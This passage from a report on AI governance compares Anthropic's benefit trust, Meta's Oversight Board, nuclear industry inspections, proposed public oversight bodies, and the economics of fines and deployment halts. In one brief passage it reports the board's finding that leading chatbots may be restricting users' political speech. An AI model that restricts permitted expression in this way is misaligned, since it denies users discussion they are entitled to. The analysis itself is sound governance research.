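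The trust has places for five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic (2026) noted that they own no shares in the company when it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. The other trustees in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees' careers support that view, though the trustees could hire specialists or elect directors with the expertise they lack.

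*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions, though the trust seems able to do so only indirectly. Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the trustees can then ask the directors they elected to object. Those directors owe their duties to the company and do not have to obey. If they refuse, the trustees can replace them, but this may take longer than releasing a model.

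The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive could break a tie. The trust existed partly to check management, but by leaving the seat empty it gave management the deciding vote for at least four months, although directors do not necessarily vote in blocs.

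### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Before then, critics mainly worried that investors could get rid of the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had published too little to show how easily. The agreement that governs the trust was still not public in early October.

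Fried considered the investors' power a strength. With the doctoral researcher Idan Reiter, he compared the trust with the independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Its parent company, Unilever, accepted these directors in 2000 and could not easily remove them. In 2021 they refused to renew the Israeli licensee's licence, and Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits. The next year Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream. Fried expects Anthropic's trustees to be more careful, because they know that investors could dismiss them.

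The share sale gave Anthropic's seven founders more power. They jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which lets them choose the three directors whom the trust does not. Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9%, however many shares Anthropic issues. If most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes follow those of ordinary shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Class F share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

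According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Anthropic's trust kept its four seats, although one of them has an additional approval requirement. Amazon and Google each own more than 13% of the company, but their shares carry no general vote. An impatient investor would therefore struggle to force a release through a shareholder vote.

Employees other than the founders hold another special class of shares, which carries votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. That is uncomfortable because in November 2023 a popular chief executive and nearly all of the staff defeated OpenAI's board. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most, and they might side with the trust. But many own shares, and a long delay to an important model could reduce their wealth.

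Financial pressure can also affect the company without any votes. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. It has raised enough to cover the first year's payments but will need a great deal of revenue for the rest. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the sale to put increasing pressure on the company's governance. A director who asked for a three-month delay would now have to consider suppliers' bills as well as a falling share price.

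### Inside knowledge against dependence

The table compares the five bodies on the points where inside oversight tends to fail.

| Body | Access to the facts | Power to delay a release | Conflict with management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's advisory council | Never met | None | Google dissolved it after protests by staff |
| Axon's ethics board | What Axon chose to bring to it | Advice only | Most members resigned |
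| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Depended heavily on the chief executive | Full legal control | Most of the directors who acted lost their seats |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Internal assessments and staff briefings | Can halt a release | No public test |
| Anthropic's trust | Notice of certain actions, plus what it learns from directors | Only through the directors it elects | No public test |

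The argument for overseers inside the company is that they can learn more than a regulator and act sooner. Under the American state laws, a regulator may first read about a model on the day of its release. A committee can ask for the full test results weeks earlier, question the people who ran the tests and request another. Employees may also speak more freely to a director than to an official, since they can share a document with a director without breaking a confidentiality agreement. A company can also act on an internal objection at once, faster than any court could. OpenAI says it can now stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

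The case against internal overseers is that they depend on the company. Financial dependence, the most familiar kind, does not explain the failures in the table very well. Google's council never had a chance to earn anything, and Axon's advisers gave up their fees in protest. OpenAI's directors depended on management for information and on employees for the company's survival. If the staff had left for Microsoft, the directors would have controlled an organisation that could not train or release anything.

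This kind of dependence is harder to fix than pay. A committee can get better information if it has its own budget to hire technical experts and can interview staff without a manager present. It can also build support by telling employees in advance what would make it stop a release. These measures would not guarantee that staff took its side, but employees would know that the committee was following a rule they had already read.

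Fried and the critics of Anthropic's trust disagree mainly about whether anyone should be able to dismiss overseers. Fried thinks that overseers whom nobody can dismiss will eventually do something so damaging to the company that it finds a way round them. The critics reply that overseers will not block anything important if the people they obstruct can dismiss them. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general offers a partial answer, because it lets the foundation replace an overseer but requires the company to warn officials about significant changes to its governance. Officials could respond better to these warnings if they also knew how the committee had been using its powers. The committee could publish, after a few months' delay, how many releases it had reviewed and how many it had delayed, without revealing anything useful to a rival or an attacker.

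## Oversight boards outside the company

OpenAI's safety committee keeps its decisions confidential, while Meta's Oversight Board publishes its rulings and the reasons for them. The board judges social media posts, not AI models, but it has overseen a technology company from outside since 2020, longer than any other body of its kind, and has already encountered most of the problems a similar board for AI developers would face.

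### How Meta's board works

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, after scandals over users' personal data and over hate speech during the killing of Rohingya people in Myanmar. The company picked four co-chairs and chose the other founding members with them. The board has since selected most new members itself. Trustees formally appoint members to three-year terms, renewable twice, and can dismiss them for breaking the code of conduct but not for an unwelcome ruling. The board had 20 members in July 2026, according to its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026).

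Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust. It put in $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take the money back if it dislikes a decision, but it can decline to add more.

A case usually starts with a user who has already appealed to Meta and lost. Meta can also refer cases itself. A committee of board members picks the few cases that raise difficult or widespread problems, and a panel of five, including someone from the region concerned, takes each one. The panel reads statements from the user and comments from the public, and questions Meta. It considers whether Meta followed its own rules, then whether those rules are compatible with human rights law. A majority of the whole board has to approve the panel's draft decision. An ordinary case takes up to 90 days, and an expedited one up to 30.

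Meta must follow the Oversight Board's ruling on whether a post stays up or comes down, unless doing so would break the law. Everything else the board recommends is advice, which Meta can refuse but must respond to publicly within 60 days.

A 2023 case from Cambodia shows the difference between the orders and the recommendations of Meta's Oversight Board. Hun Sen, then the prime minister, had threatened political opponents with violence in a Facebook video. The board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Kenji Yoshino, a law professor and board member, recalls that members were anxious because Hun Sen could have thrown Facebook out of the country (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026, *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?*). Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

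Yoshino says that Meta has never disobeyed a binding ruling. But he thinks the board's recommendations have mattered more than its rulings, because many of the cases it sees involve plain mistakes that Meta would have corrected if anyone there had looked properly, and a recommendation can address the cause of such mistakes.

### Who counts the recommendations

By July 2026 the Oversight Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025.

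The Oversight Board's supporters most often quote the figure that Meta has adopted about 75% of the board's recommendations. In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years, the board writes without qualification that Meta "has implemented" that share. Two board members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), are more careful in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, where they describe the figure as the board's own count and include recommendations that Meta adopted only in part.

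The board's data team asks Meta for proof and publishes an assessment separate from Meta's. But the board still relies on evidence that Meta supplies, and it has some reason to interpret "in part" generously because it is counting its own successes.

A percentage also gives every recommendation the same weight. At the board's request, Meta now tells users which rule they have allegedly broken, which helps a great many people and takes the company little effort. The board also asked Meta to publish the data it uses to check how accurately it enforces its rule on violence and incitement. Meta has not done so, though outsiders would learn more from that data than from the notices to users.

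The board has evidence that some of its recommendations had an effect. It persuaded Meta to allow an Iranian protest slogan, roughly "down with Khamenei", that moderators had been removing as a death threat. The number of Instagram posts containing the slogan then rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. The board also made 32 recommendations about cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before removal and sometimes left harmful ones up for months. Meta reported that for 90% of the tasks in the programme's review queues, the time to a final decision fell by 96% between late 2022 and early 2023. Both figures are before-and-after comparisons. The slogan might have spread anyway during a wave of protests, but the fall in review times is harder to explain without the recommendations.

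### The policy changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme and relax rules that had protected immigrants and LGBT people. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* says he reportedly consulted only a "handful" of people at Meta. He did not consult the Oversight Board, and one of its co-chairs later said the changes had come as a surprise.

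Meta broke no promise when it rewrote its rules without asking the Oversight Board. Its charter requires Meta to follow the board's decisions on individual posts and respond to its recommendations, but not to consult the board before changing the rules. The board therefore had no say in the largest change to Meta's content moderation since the board was created, although it could overrule Meta on a single video from Cambodia.

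In February the Global Coalition for Tech Justice, which represents more than 250 civil society groups and campaigners, called on all the board's members to resign. It argued that by staying they helped Meta hide its disregard for human rights behind a board without real power. The co-chairs replied that they were investigating how the changes affected current cases, and would keep issuing binding decisions, as well as recommendations that Meta had to answer. In April the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and asked it to assess their effects on human rights. Because these were nonbinding recommendations, the new rules stayed in place.

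Most members of Axon's ethics board had resigned in a similar position, and Axon paused work on its armed drones. Members of Meta's oversight board had less to gain by leaving, because the policy was already in force and had the chief executive's support. Resigning would also have left users with nobody outside Meta to hear their appeals. Meta later asked the board how to extend community notes, the user-written corrections that replaced fact-checkers in the United States, to other countries. That is some evidence that staying was worthwhile, although the board was advising on how to carry out a policy Meta had already chosen.

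The trust had enough money to run the board until 2027. In 2026 Meta added enough for operations through 2028 and promised to keep referring cases, as co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*. A member who starts a three-year term in late 2026 will still be in office when the money is due to run out. Irrevocable funding protects the board from punishment for a ruling it has already made, but much less from the pressure of knowing that Meta must soon decide whether to pay for another year.

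### The board's case for overseeing AI

The Oversight Board would like AI companies to accept similar oversight. Its open letter of 1 October 2026, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), is addressed to the people building AI and opens with the warnings they have given policymakers and the public for years. By then the leading developers had largely accepted the principle of outside oversight, and the remaining argument is about how to design it. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported in July that the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release.

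Suzanne Nossel, another board member, drew on her experience there to set out what effective oversight would require (Nossel, 2026, *Tying Tech to the Mast*). The title refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Meta similarly gave up a power when it agreed to binding rulings, before it knew which decisions it would regret. However, the binding rulings did not cover the decision that mattered most, in January 2025. Nossel has also criticised the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, arguing that nobody can enforce it and that it does not recognise the rights of Claude's users.

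Yoshino and Lemos give the most detailed list of conditions. They want a board with irrevocable funding, whose members come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and can be removed only for cause. It would judge a company against standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, such as human rights law or a charter adopted in advance. It would publish its decisions with reasons, and the company would have to obey some of them and respond publicly to the rest. Anthropic's trust falls short because its trustees serve one-year terms and its governing agreement was secret when Yoshino and Lemos wrote.

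Their own board would satisfy nearly all of these conditions, which might make a reader suspicious. It also satisfied them in January 2025. The list does not require the company to consult the board before a major decision, and for AI that may be the most important condition.

No AI company had publicly taken up the offer by July 2026, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. Other social media companies had refused too. Several platforms told Kate Klonick, a law professor who watched the board being set up, that they did not need one because their reputations were not suffering as Meta's was. Yoshino adds that rivals did not want to share confidential material with a body that Meta had created, or to give Meta the credit. They could also read the published rulings for free. In the discussion with Frazier and colleagues, he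 says that if the board were starting today, many companies should pay for it, and there should be more than one such board so that none has too much power. He fears that AI companies will not act until they have a crisis as bad as Meta's.

Another objection is that a private board may make a company look accountable and so delay legislation. Yoshino has seen no evidence that Meta's board did this, and notes that the EU regulated social media anyway. It is hard to know what legislators would have done without the board, particularly in the United States, where Congress has passed very little.

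### Reviewing decisions after the fact

Meta's Oversight Board nearly always rules on something that has already happened. This is tolerable for a deleted post because Meta can restore it, which stops most of the damage, although an election or a protest may have passed in the meantime.

Suppose Tarn releases its model on 1 March without the extra safeguards, and a board like Meta's accepts a complaint about it on 1 April. An expedited ruling could arrive as late as 1 May, and an ordinary one as late as the end of June. By then, anyone who wanted the model's help with a weapon would have had at least two months to get it. Tarn could then withdraw the model from its servers, but if it had published the weights, it could not recall the copies people had downloaded. A ruling would also come too late to prevent harm done before release, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

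Other harms from AI are much more like Meta's cases. A chatbot might refuse to discuss a government's critics, or a company might close the account of a user who wrote about suicide. Each case is small and reversible, similar ones recur thousands of times, and a ruling on one can guide the rest. The board has already begun to study such behaviour without any company's permission. For its July 2026 report, it put prompts about political speech to ten models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and warned that leading models might be restricting their users' expression. Any outsider can run such a study, but only on models that developers have released.

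Klonick thinks the common criticism that Meta's board hears too few cases, perhaps one in 100,000, is misguided because most of the cases it doesn't hear are simple errors. Caseload would be even less of a problem for frontier models, since each developer makes only a few major releases a year and a board could look at all of them. Expertise is the greater difficulty. Kevin Frazier, who runs a university programme on AI law, doubts that any board would have the knowledge, time and resources to judge something like the release of an agent that could replace thousands of workers.

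A board could still be useful before release if it ruled on general questions instead of individual models. Tarn and its auditor, for example, disagreed about whether the norm concerned what a model can do or what it will usually agree to do, a question that does not depend on any particular model. A board could spend 90 days on it in the spring, hear from the public and publish an answer, which the auditor could apply within a day when the next model was ready in the autumn. Meta's board already gives advisory opinions on general policies at the company's request. To work for AI, such opinions would have to bind the developer, and someone other than the developer would have to be able to request them.

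The board would still have to get its facts from people with earlier access. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September calling on every frontier AI company to let independent evaluators work inside it and examine its models, serious incidents, and training and deployment practices. The signatories want each company to host several organisations with different expertise, full control over what they write and no payment that depends on their findings. The evaluators would also disclose what access they had and where they disagreed with one another or with the company's staff. Meta's board, by contrast, has what Yoshino calls a "keyhole" into the company and relies on Meta to answer its questions. An AI board with equally limited access would have had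 little chance of discovering that Tarn had tested the wrong version of its model.

### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

The American nuclear industry has had inspectors with deep access since 1979. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down that March, and by December the companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect them. The companies fund INPO through dues, and their executives sit on its board.

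The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) evaluates each plant about every two years. A team of roughly 20 people, including some borrowed from other companies' plants, spends around two weeks on site. They watch operators in the control room, follow maintenance crews, read records and question managers. The team then discusses its findings with the plant's managers, who have to say how they will fix the faults, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The chief executives of all the companies see every plant's grade at an annual meeting, but the grades are not made public.

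Embarrassment is one reason operators submit, because an executive whose plant gets a 4 has to sit in a room with competitors who know it. The industry's mutual insurer also requires membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. In addition, the operators are what the political scientist Joseph Rees called "hostages of each other". Under federal law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator can owe more than $150 million for each of its reactors. An accident anywhere could also turn the public against every plant in the country.

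They also know that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can close a plant, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years while it was running and making money, with little result. Early in 1988, while the reactors were still shut, INPO's president sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment of its management, repeating much of that criticism, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

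The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s. The regulator tightened its rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. INPO has also missed serious faults. Neither it nor the regulator noticed that acid was eating through the steel lid of the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. When workers found the damage in 2002, only a thin inner lining was left to hold back the pressure.

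AI developers, like nuclear operators, fear a disaster at a rival, but they would bear less of the cost. No law makes Anthropic pay for damage that OpenAI's models cause, and a scandal at one company may send its customers to another. In 1979 most electricity companies had local monopolies, so a utility in Georgia lost nothing by helping one in Ohio. Tarn has competitors, and it would not want their engineers to spend two weeks reading its training code. Competition doesn't rule out a body like INPO, which survived when several states opened their electricity markets, but by then it had existed for almost 20 years.

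AI technology is also less settled than nuclear power. Most American reactors use one of two similar designs and run for decades, so an inspector who has seen ten plants can recognize a well-run one. No one has comparable experience of well-run frontier AI companies. American regulators also lack a clear statutory power to close an AI developer that its peers have graded poorly.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body that would test models before release. The industry would fund it and the federal government would oversee it. Reviews would be voluntary at first but could eventually become binding rules on access to the most powerful systems, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Federal oversight would give the body something like the backing that INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, gets from the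 nuclear regulator, provided the government was willing to act on a bad result. The body would probably need its own permanent inspectors, since it could hardly borrow them from rival developers. Nothing in the proposal would make developers pay for one another's accidents, so a company with a poor grade would have less to fear from its peers than a nuclear operator does.

### An American safety board and a European panel

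Unlike Meta's board and INPO, public bodies can have a legal right to information that companies would prefer not to give. Senator Mark Warner's AI Safety Board bill would create a body with this right in the United States. Developers would have to give the board access to a model 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days or 72 hours, depending on the kind of incident.

The 45-day access period is 15 days longer than the one in Executive Order 14409, which developers can decline. It may still be too short if the board finds a problem. If its testers needed two weeks to discover the fault in Tarn's weapons test, and Tarn needed six weeks to build the safeguards, the model would be ready 56 days after the board first saw it, 11 days after the access period ended. Tarn might release the model before then unless someone had the power to make it wait.

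Opponents blocked the bill on 29 September 2026. It had not become law by early December, and it faces the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act. Warner could introduce it again.

The best-known such body in America is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It can demand evidence from an airline but cannot order the airline to change anything. It reports that recipients have acted on more than 80% of its recommendations, slightly above the figure for Meta's board, but both figures are weaker evidence because each board did its own counting. Its members have five-year terms, but in May 2025 President Trump dismissed one before the end of the term. A public board's money and membership are free from the company's influence but may be subject to the government's.

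The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission chooses up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. They must be independent of AI developers and publish a declaration of their interests.

The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that it suspects a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the Act's strictest duties. Suppose Tarn trains a small model on the answers of a much larger one and stays below 10^25 operations, so it doesn't have to notify the Commission. If a panel member tests the released model and finds that it can plan a cyberattack, they could persuade their colleagues to issue an alert. The Commission could then investigate and designate the model as posing systemic risk.

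The Commission does not have to do any of this. The panel also has no inspectors of its own and must ask the Commission to request any confidential information it needs from a developer. But an official who ignores a written warning from named scientists will have to explain why if the harm occurs. The alert works best for dangers that officials have overlooked, and would do little about a danger they know of and have decided to tolerate.

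### Access against publicity

| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Access | Power | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Mostly the board itself, with formal appointment by trustees | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | Meta's answers to its questions | Binding on individual posts, advisory on policy | Full decisions and Meta's responses |
| INPO | The member companies | The member companies, through dues | Two weeks inside each plant, about every two years | Grades that affect insurance and reputation | Almost nothing |
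| AI Safety Board (proposed) | The federal government | Congress would decide | Models 45 days before release, plus incident reports | Would require access and reports | Nothing yet |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | The European Commission | Published information, and more if the Commission requests it | Can alert the AI Office, which need not act | Members' names and interests |

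Of the existing oversight bodies, INPO has the most access to the companies it oversees and publishes the least, while Meta's board is nearly the opposite. Publishing less probably helps a body get more access. A plant manager will more readily show an inspector a badly maintained pump if the inspector's report will never be made public, and Meta has an obvious reason to answer the board's questions narrowly when its answers may appear in a published ruling.

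An AI board would have to weigh publishing its findings against keeping developers candid. INPO, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, can keep its findings confidential because the public also has a regulator, which permanently stations inspectors at every plant and publishes most of its reports. American AI developers have no such regulator. If they created a confidential institute like INPO now, its grades might well improve their conduct, but people outside the industry would have no independent way to check whether they had.

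## Penalties and the incentive to comply

The owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant did little about INPO's criticism until the federal regulator closed its reactors, which made ignoring the inspectors expensive. An AI developer tempted to break a rule may also compare what it would gain with what it expects to lose.

### When a fine deters

Tarn could earn an extra $50 million by releasing its model six weeks early, without the required safeguards. The figure is illustrative, since outsiders rarely know how much a company would gain from a shortcut. The gain is g, the chance of getting caught is p and the fine is F.

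If Tarn keeps its gain, g, even when caught, complying is more profitable only if the expected fine, pF, is greater than g. With a gain of $50 million, a $1 million fine cannot deter Tarn, because it would still be $49 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. A $150 million fine deters Tarn if the chance of detection is above 50/150, or about 33%.

If Tarn has to give up the gain when caught, it keeps g with probability 1 − p and loses F with probability p. Compliance then pays if pF > (1 − p)g, which simplifies to p > g/(g + F). With a $1 million fine, the chance of detection has to exceed 50/51, or 98%. With a $150 million fine, it has to exceed 50/200, or 25%.

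A detection rate of 98% is unrealistic. Dyck and colleagues estimated that about two-thirds of large corporate frauds go undetected. If regulators caught a third of violations by AI developers, the fine would have to exceed $150 million to deter Tarn if it kept the gain, or $100 million if it forfeited it. Forfeiture is also hard to enforce in full, because some of the customers Tarn won by releasing early will stay.

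These conditions treat a company as one person who cares only about the average result. In practice, a manager may get the bonus for an early release while shareholders pay the fine, and a small laboratory may go bankrupt before it pays $150 million. But bad publicity and private lawsuits can deter a company even if the fine is trivial.

Large fines also discourage companies from admitting violations, but the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a regulator can reduce the penalty for companies that confess without weakening deterrence. Suppose Tarn gains $50 million from a violation and has a 30% chance of being caught. If caught, it must return the gain and pay a $150 million fine, so its expected loss from staying silent is 30% of $200 million, or $60 million. If companies that confess only have to return the gain, Tarn loses $50 million by confessing, which is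 less than it expects to lose by staying silent. It still earns nothing from the violation.

### When the overseer also chooses

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that crime depends on the chance of detection and the size of the penalty. As Spengler explains, Becker's analysis favours the largest possible penalty with very little detection, because catching people costs money and raising a fine does not. The political scientist George Tsebelis objected that police and inspectors also respond to incentives. In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), he treats crime as a game between offenders and the police, now usually called the inspection game.

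Suppose an inspection costs the overseer $2 million and always finds a violation if there is one. Assume also that missing a violation costs the overseer $20 million in public harm and blame. If Tarn is caught, it gives up its gain from the violation. The table shows each side's gains and losses in millions of dollars.

| | Overseer inspects | Overseer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn complies | Tarn 0, overseer −2 | Tarn 0, overseer 0 |
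| Tarn violates | Tarn −150, overseer −2 | Tarn +50, overseer −20 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the overseer always inspects, Tarn complies, and the inspections waste money. If the overseer then stops inspecting, Tarn starts violating the rules, and inspections become worthwhile again. In equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with probabilities such that neither can gain by changing its own.

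Let v be the chance that Tarn violates, c the cost of an inspection and d the cost of a missed violation. The overseer pays c if it inspects and expects to lose vd if it doesn't. It is willing to choose at random between the two only if they cost the same, so v = c/d, which is 2/20, or 10%. Tarn is willing to choose at random between violating and complying only if its expected gain from violating, (1 − p)g, equals its expected penalty, pF. The inspection rate p is therefore g/(g + F), or 25%.

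The violation rate, c/d, does not depend on the fine. If the legislature doubles the fine to $300 million, the inspection rate falls to 50/350, or 14%, but Tarn still violates 10% of the time. The larger fine makes Tarn more cautious at first, but the overseer then finds fewer violations and cuts its inspections until violating is as profitable as before. Tsebelis concludes that higher penalties change the behaviour of the police and not the amount of crime. In *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993), two more complicated versions of the game give the same result. To reduce violations in the simple game, a government has to make inspections cheaper or increase the overseer's loss from a missed violation. Halving the cost of an inspection would halve the violation rate to 5%.

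This result holds only if Tarn would comply when it knew it would be inspected, so it doesn't justify small fines. If Tarn keeps its gain and the fine is $1 million, it violates every time, however often the overseer inspects. Raising the fine to $150 million would cut violations from 100% to 10%, but further increases would have no effect.

The result also depends on the overseer being free to change its inspection rate. If the overseer instead publicly commits to inspecting 26% of the time, and Tarn believes it, Tarn does best to comply every time. The overseer then spends $520,000 on average, compared with expected costs of $2 million in the original equilibrium. Higher fines also become useful again, because a $300 million fine would achieve the same compliance with an inspection rate of 15%.

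A commitment to inspect developers is hard to keep. Once every developer complies, inspections find no violations, which gives a finance ministry looking for savings a reason to cut their funding. A statute can help by fixing how often inspections happen, as Illinois has done by requiring annual audits from 2028.

An overseer may also be unable to inspect as often as it would like. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office gained its enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If such a unit could inspect Tarn only 20% of the time, a $150 million fine would not deter Tarn at all, because the inspection rate required at that fine is 25%. A $300 million fine would reduce violations to 10%. Tsebelis's argument is therefore weakest for understaffed regulators, and most AI regulators are probably understaffed.

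Other versions of the game give different answers. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game using findings mainly from British crime studies, and concludes that harsher punishment may reduce offending, though less reliably than rewards for obeying the law. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) reaches the opposite conclusion from the simple game about paying inspectors for results. The inspection game is better for showing that an overseer's incentives matter than for predicting the effect of a particular fine.

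### Users and regulators in evolutionary models

Users can also put pressure on developers by refusing to use products they don't trust. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators together. Users choose whether to trust and use an AI system, developers choose whether to follow the rules or cut corners, and regulators choose whether to enforce the rules. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which people tend to copy members of their own group who are doing better, rather than calculate the best strategy.

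Enforcement takes effort, so if regulators gain nothing from it, the lax ones do better and others copy them. Alalawi and colleagues found two ways to prevent this. Governments can reward regulators who do their job well, which produces some safe development and some trust as long as unsafe AI isn't too risky for users. Users can also trust AI only when its regulator is effective, which leads to safe development as long as enforcement isn't too burdensome.

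The risk to users determines whether they have a reason to stay away from AI systems. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), a follow-up with language models as the players, an unsafe system gives users only a fraction of the benefit of a safe one, and the fraction can be negative. If a safe system is worth $10 to a user and an unsafe one is worth $5, the user gains either way, and developers feel no pressure. If an unsafe one instead costs the user $20, the user should stay away once more than a third of systems are unsafe.

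Conditional trust requires users to know how good the regulator is. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) notes that earlier work did not explain how users would find this out, and adds commentators who can investigate developers, acting as a form of "soft" regulation. *Trust or Check?* (2026) criticizes most of these models for treating trust as a single decision. It models repeated use instead, and defines trust as checking a system less often.

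The assumption about regulators seems harder to defend. The models contain many regulators who copy their more successful peers, but frontier developers face one AI Office and a few state agencies. Users can't easily choose a product with a better regulator when the same agency oversees all the products, and their choices don't protect people who never use these products. The models do suggest an inexpensive reform. If regulators published how many inspections they carried out and what they found, users and legislators could at least tell an active regulator from an inactive one.

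### How large the fines are

California's SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. They apply to failures to publish or report what the law requires, false statements about catastrophic risk, and breaches of a developer's own framework, and only the attorney general can sue (California Business and Professions Code, section 22757.15). An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

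When New York amended the RAISE Act, it similarly cut the maximum fines by 90%. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

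The table applies these maximums to a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue that stands to gain $50 million from one violation.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of revenue | Detection needed if the developer keeps the gain | Detection needed if it forfeits the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.02% | Cannot deter | 98% |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.02% | Cannot deter | 98% |
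| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 0.06% | Cannot deter | 94% |
| EU AI Act | $150 million | 3% | 33% | 25% |

Even the $30 million maximum fine that New York abandoned would be too small if the developer kept what it gained from the violation. The state fines look more adequate for missed reports. A company saves perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars by skipping a report, so a $1 million fine could deter it from doing so. The same fine is much less likely to deter a company from hiding a test result that would delay a release.

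Penalties for separate violations can add up. Forlini reports that OpenAI promised in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project complains that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any tiers. Even if a court counted each of the 12 missing tiers as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $12 million. OpenAI did assess the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, but that framework has no category for loss of control.

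### Orders to stop

A regulator that can halt a model's deployment does not have to estimate the developer's gain. If Tarn releases a model six weeks early and then has to withdraw it for six weeks, it loses roughly what it gained, whether or not the model succeeded. Unlike a fine, a halt also prevents further harm.

Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market under the AI Act. New York's attorney general will be able to ask a court for an injunction as well as a penalty, according to PYMNTS. The penalty clause in California's SB 53 provides only for a fine, so the state has to rely on other laws to seek an injunction.

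Halts are harder to use than fines because they also affect customers. A hospital that uses Tarn's model to schedule operations would be disrupted despite having done nothing wrong, and may object to the regulator. The more people depend on a model, the less believable the threat to withdraw it becomes. A narrower order can avoid some of these problems, for example by blocking new customers or switching off one dangerous feature. Withdrawing a model from sale also doesn't stop the developer from using it internally.

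### From persuasion to shutdown

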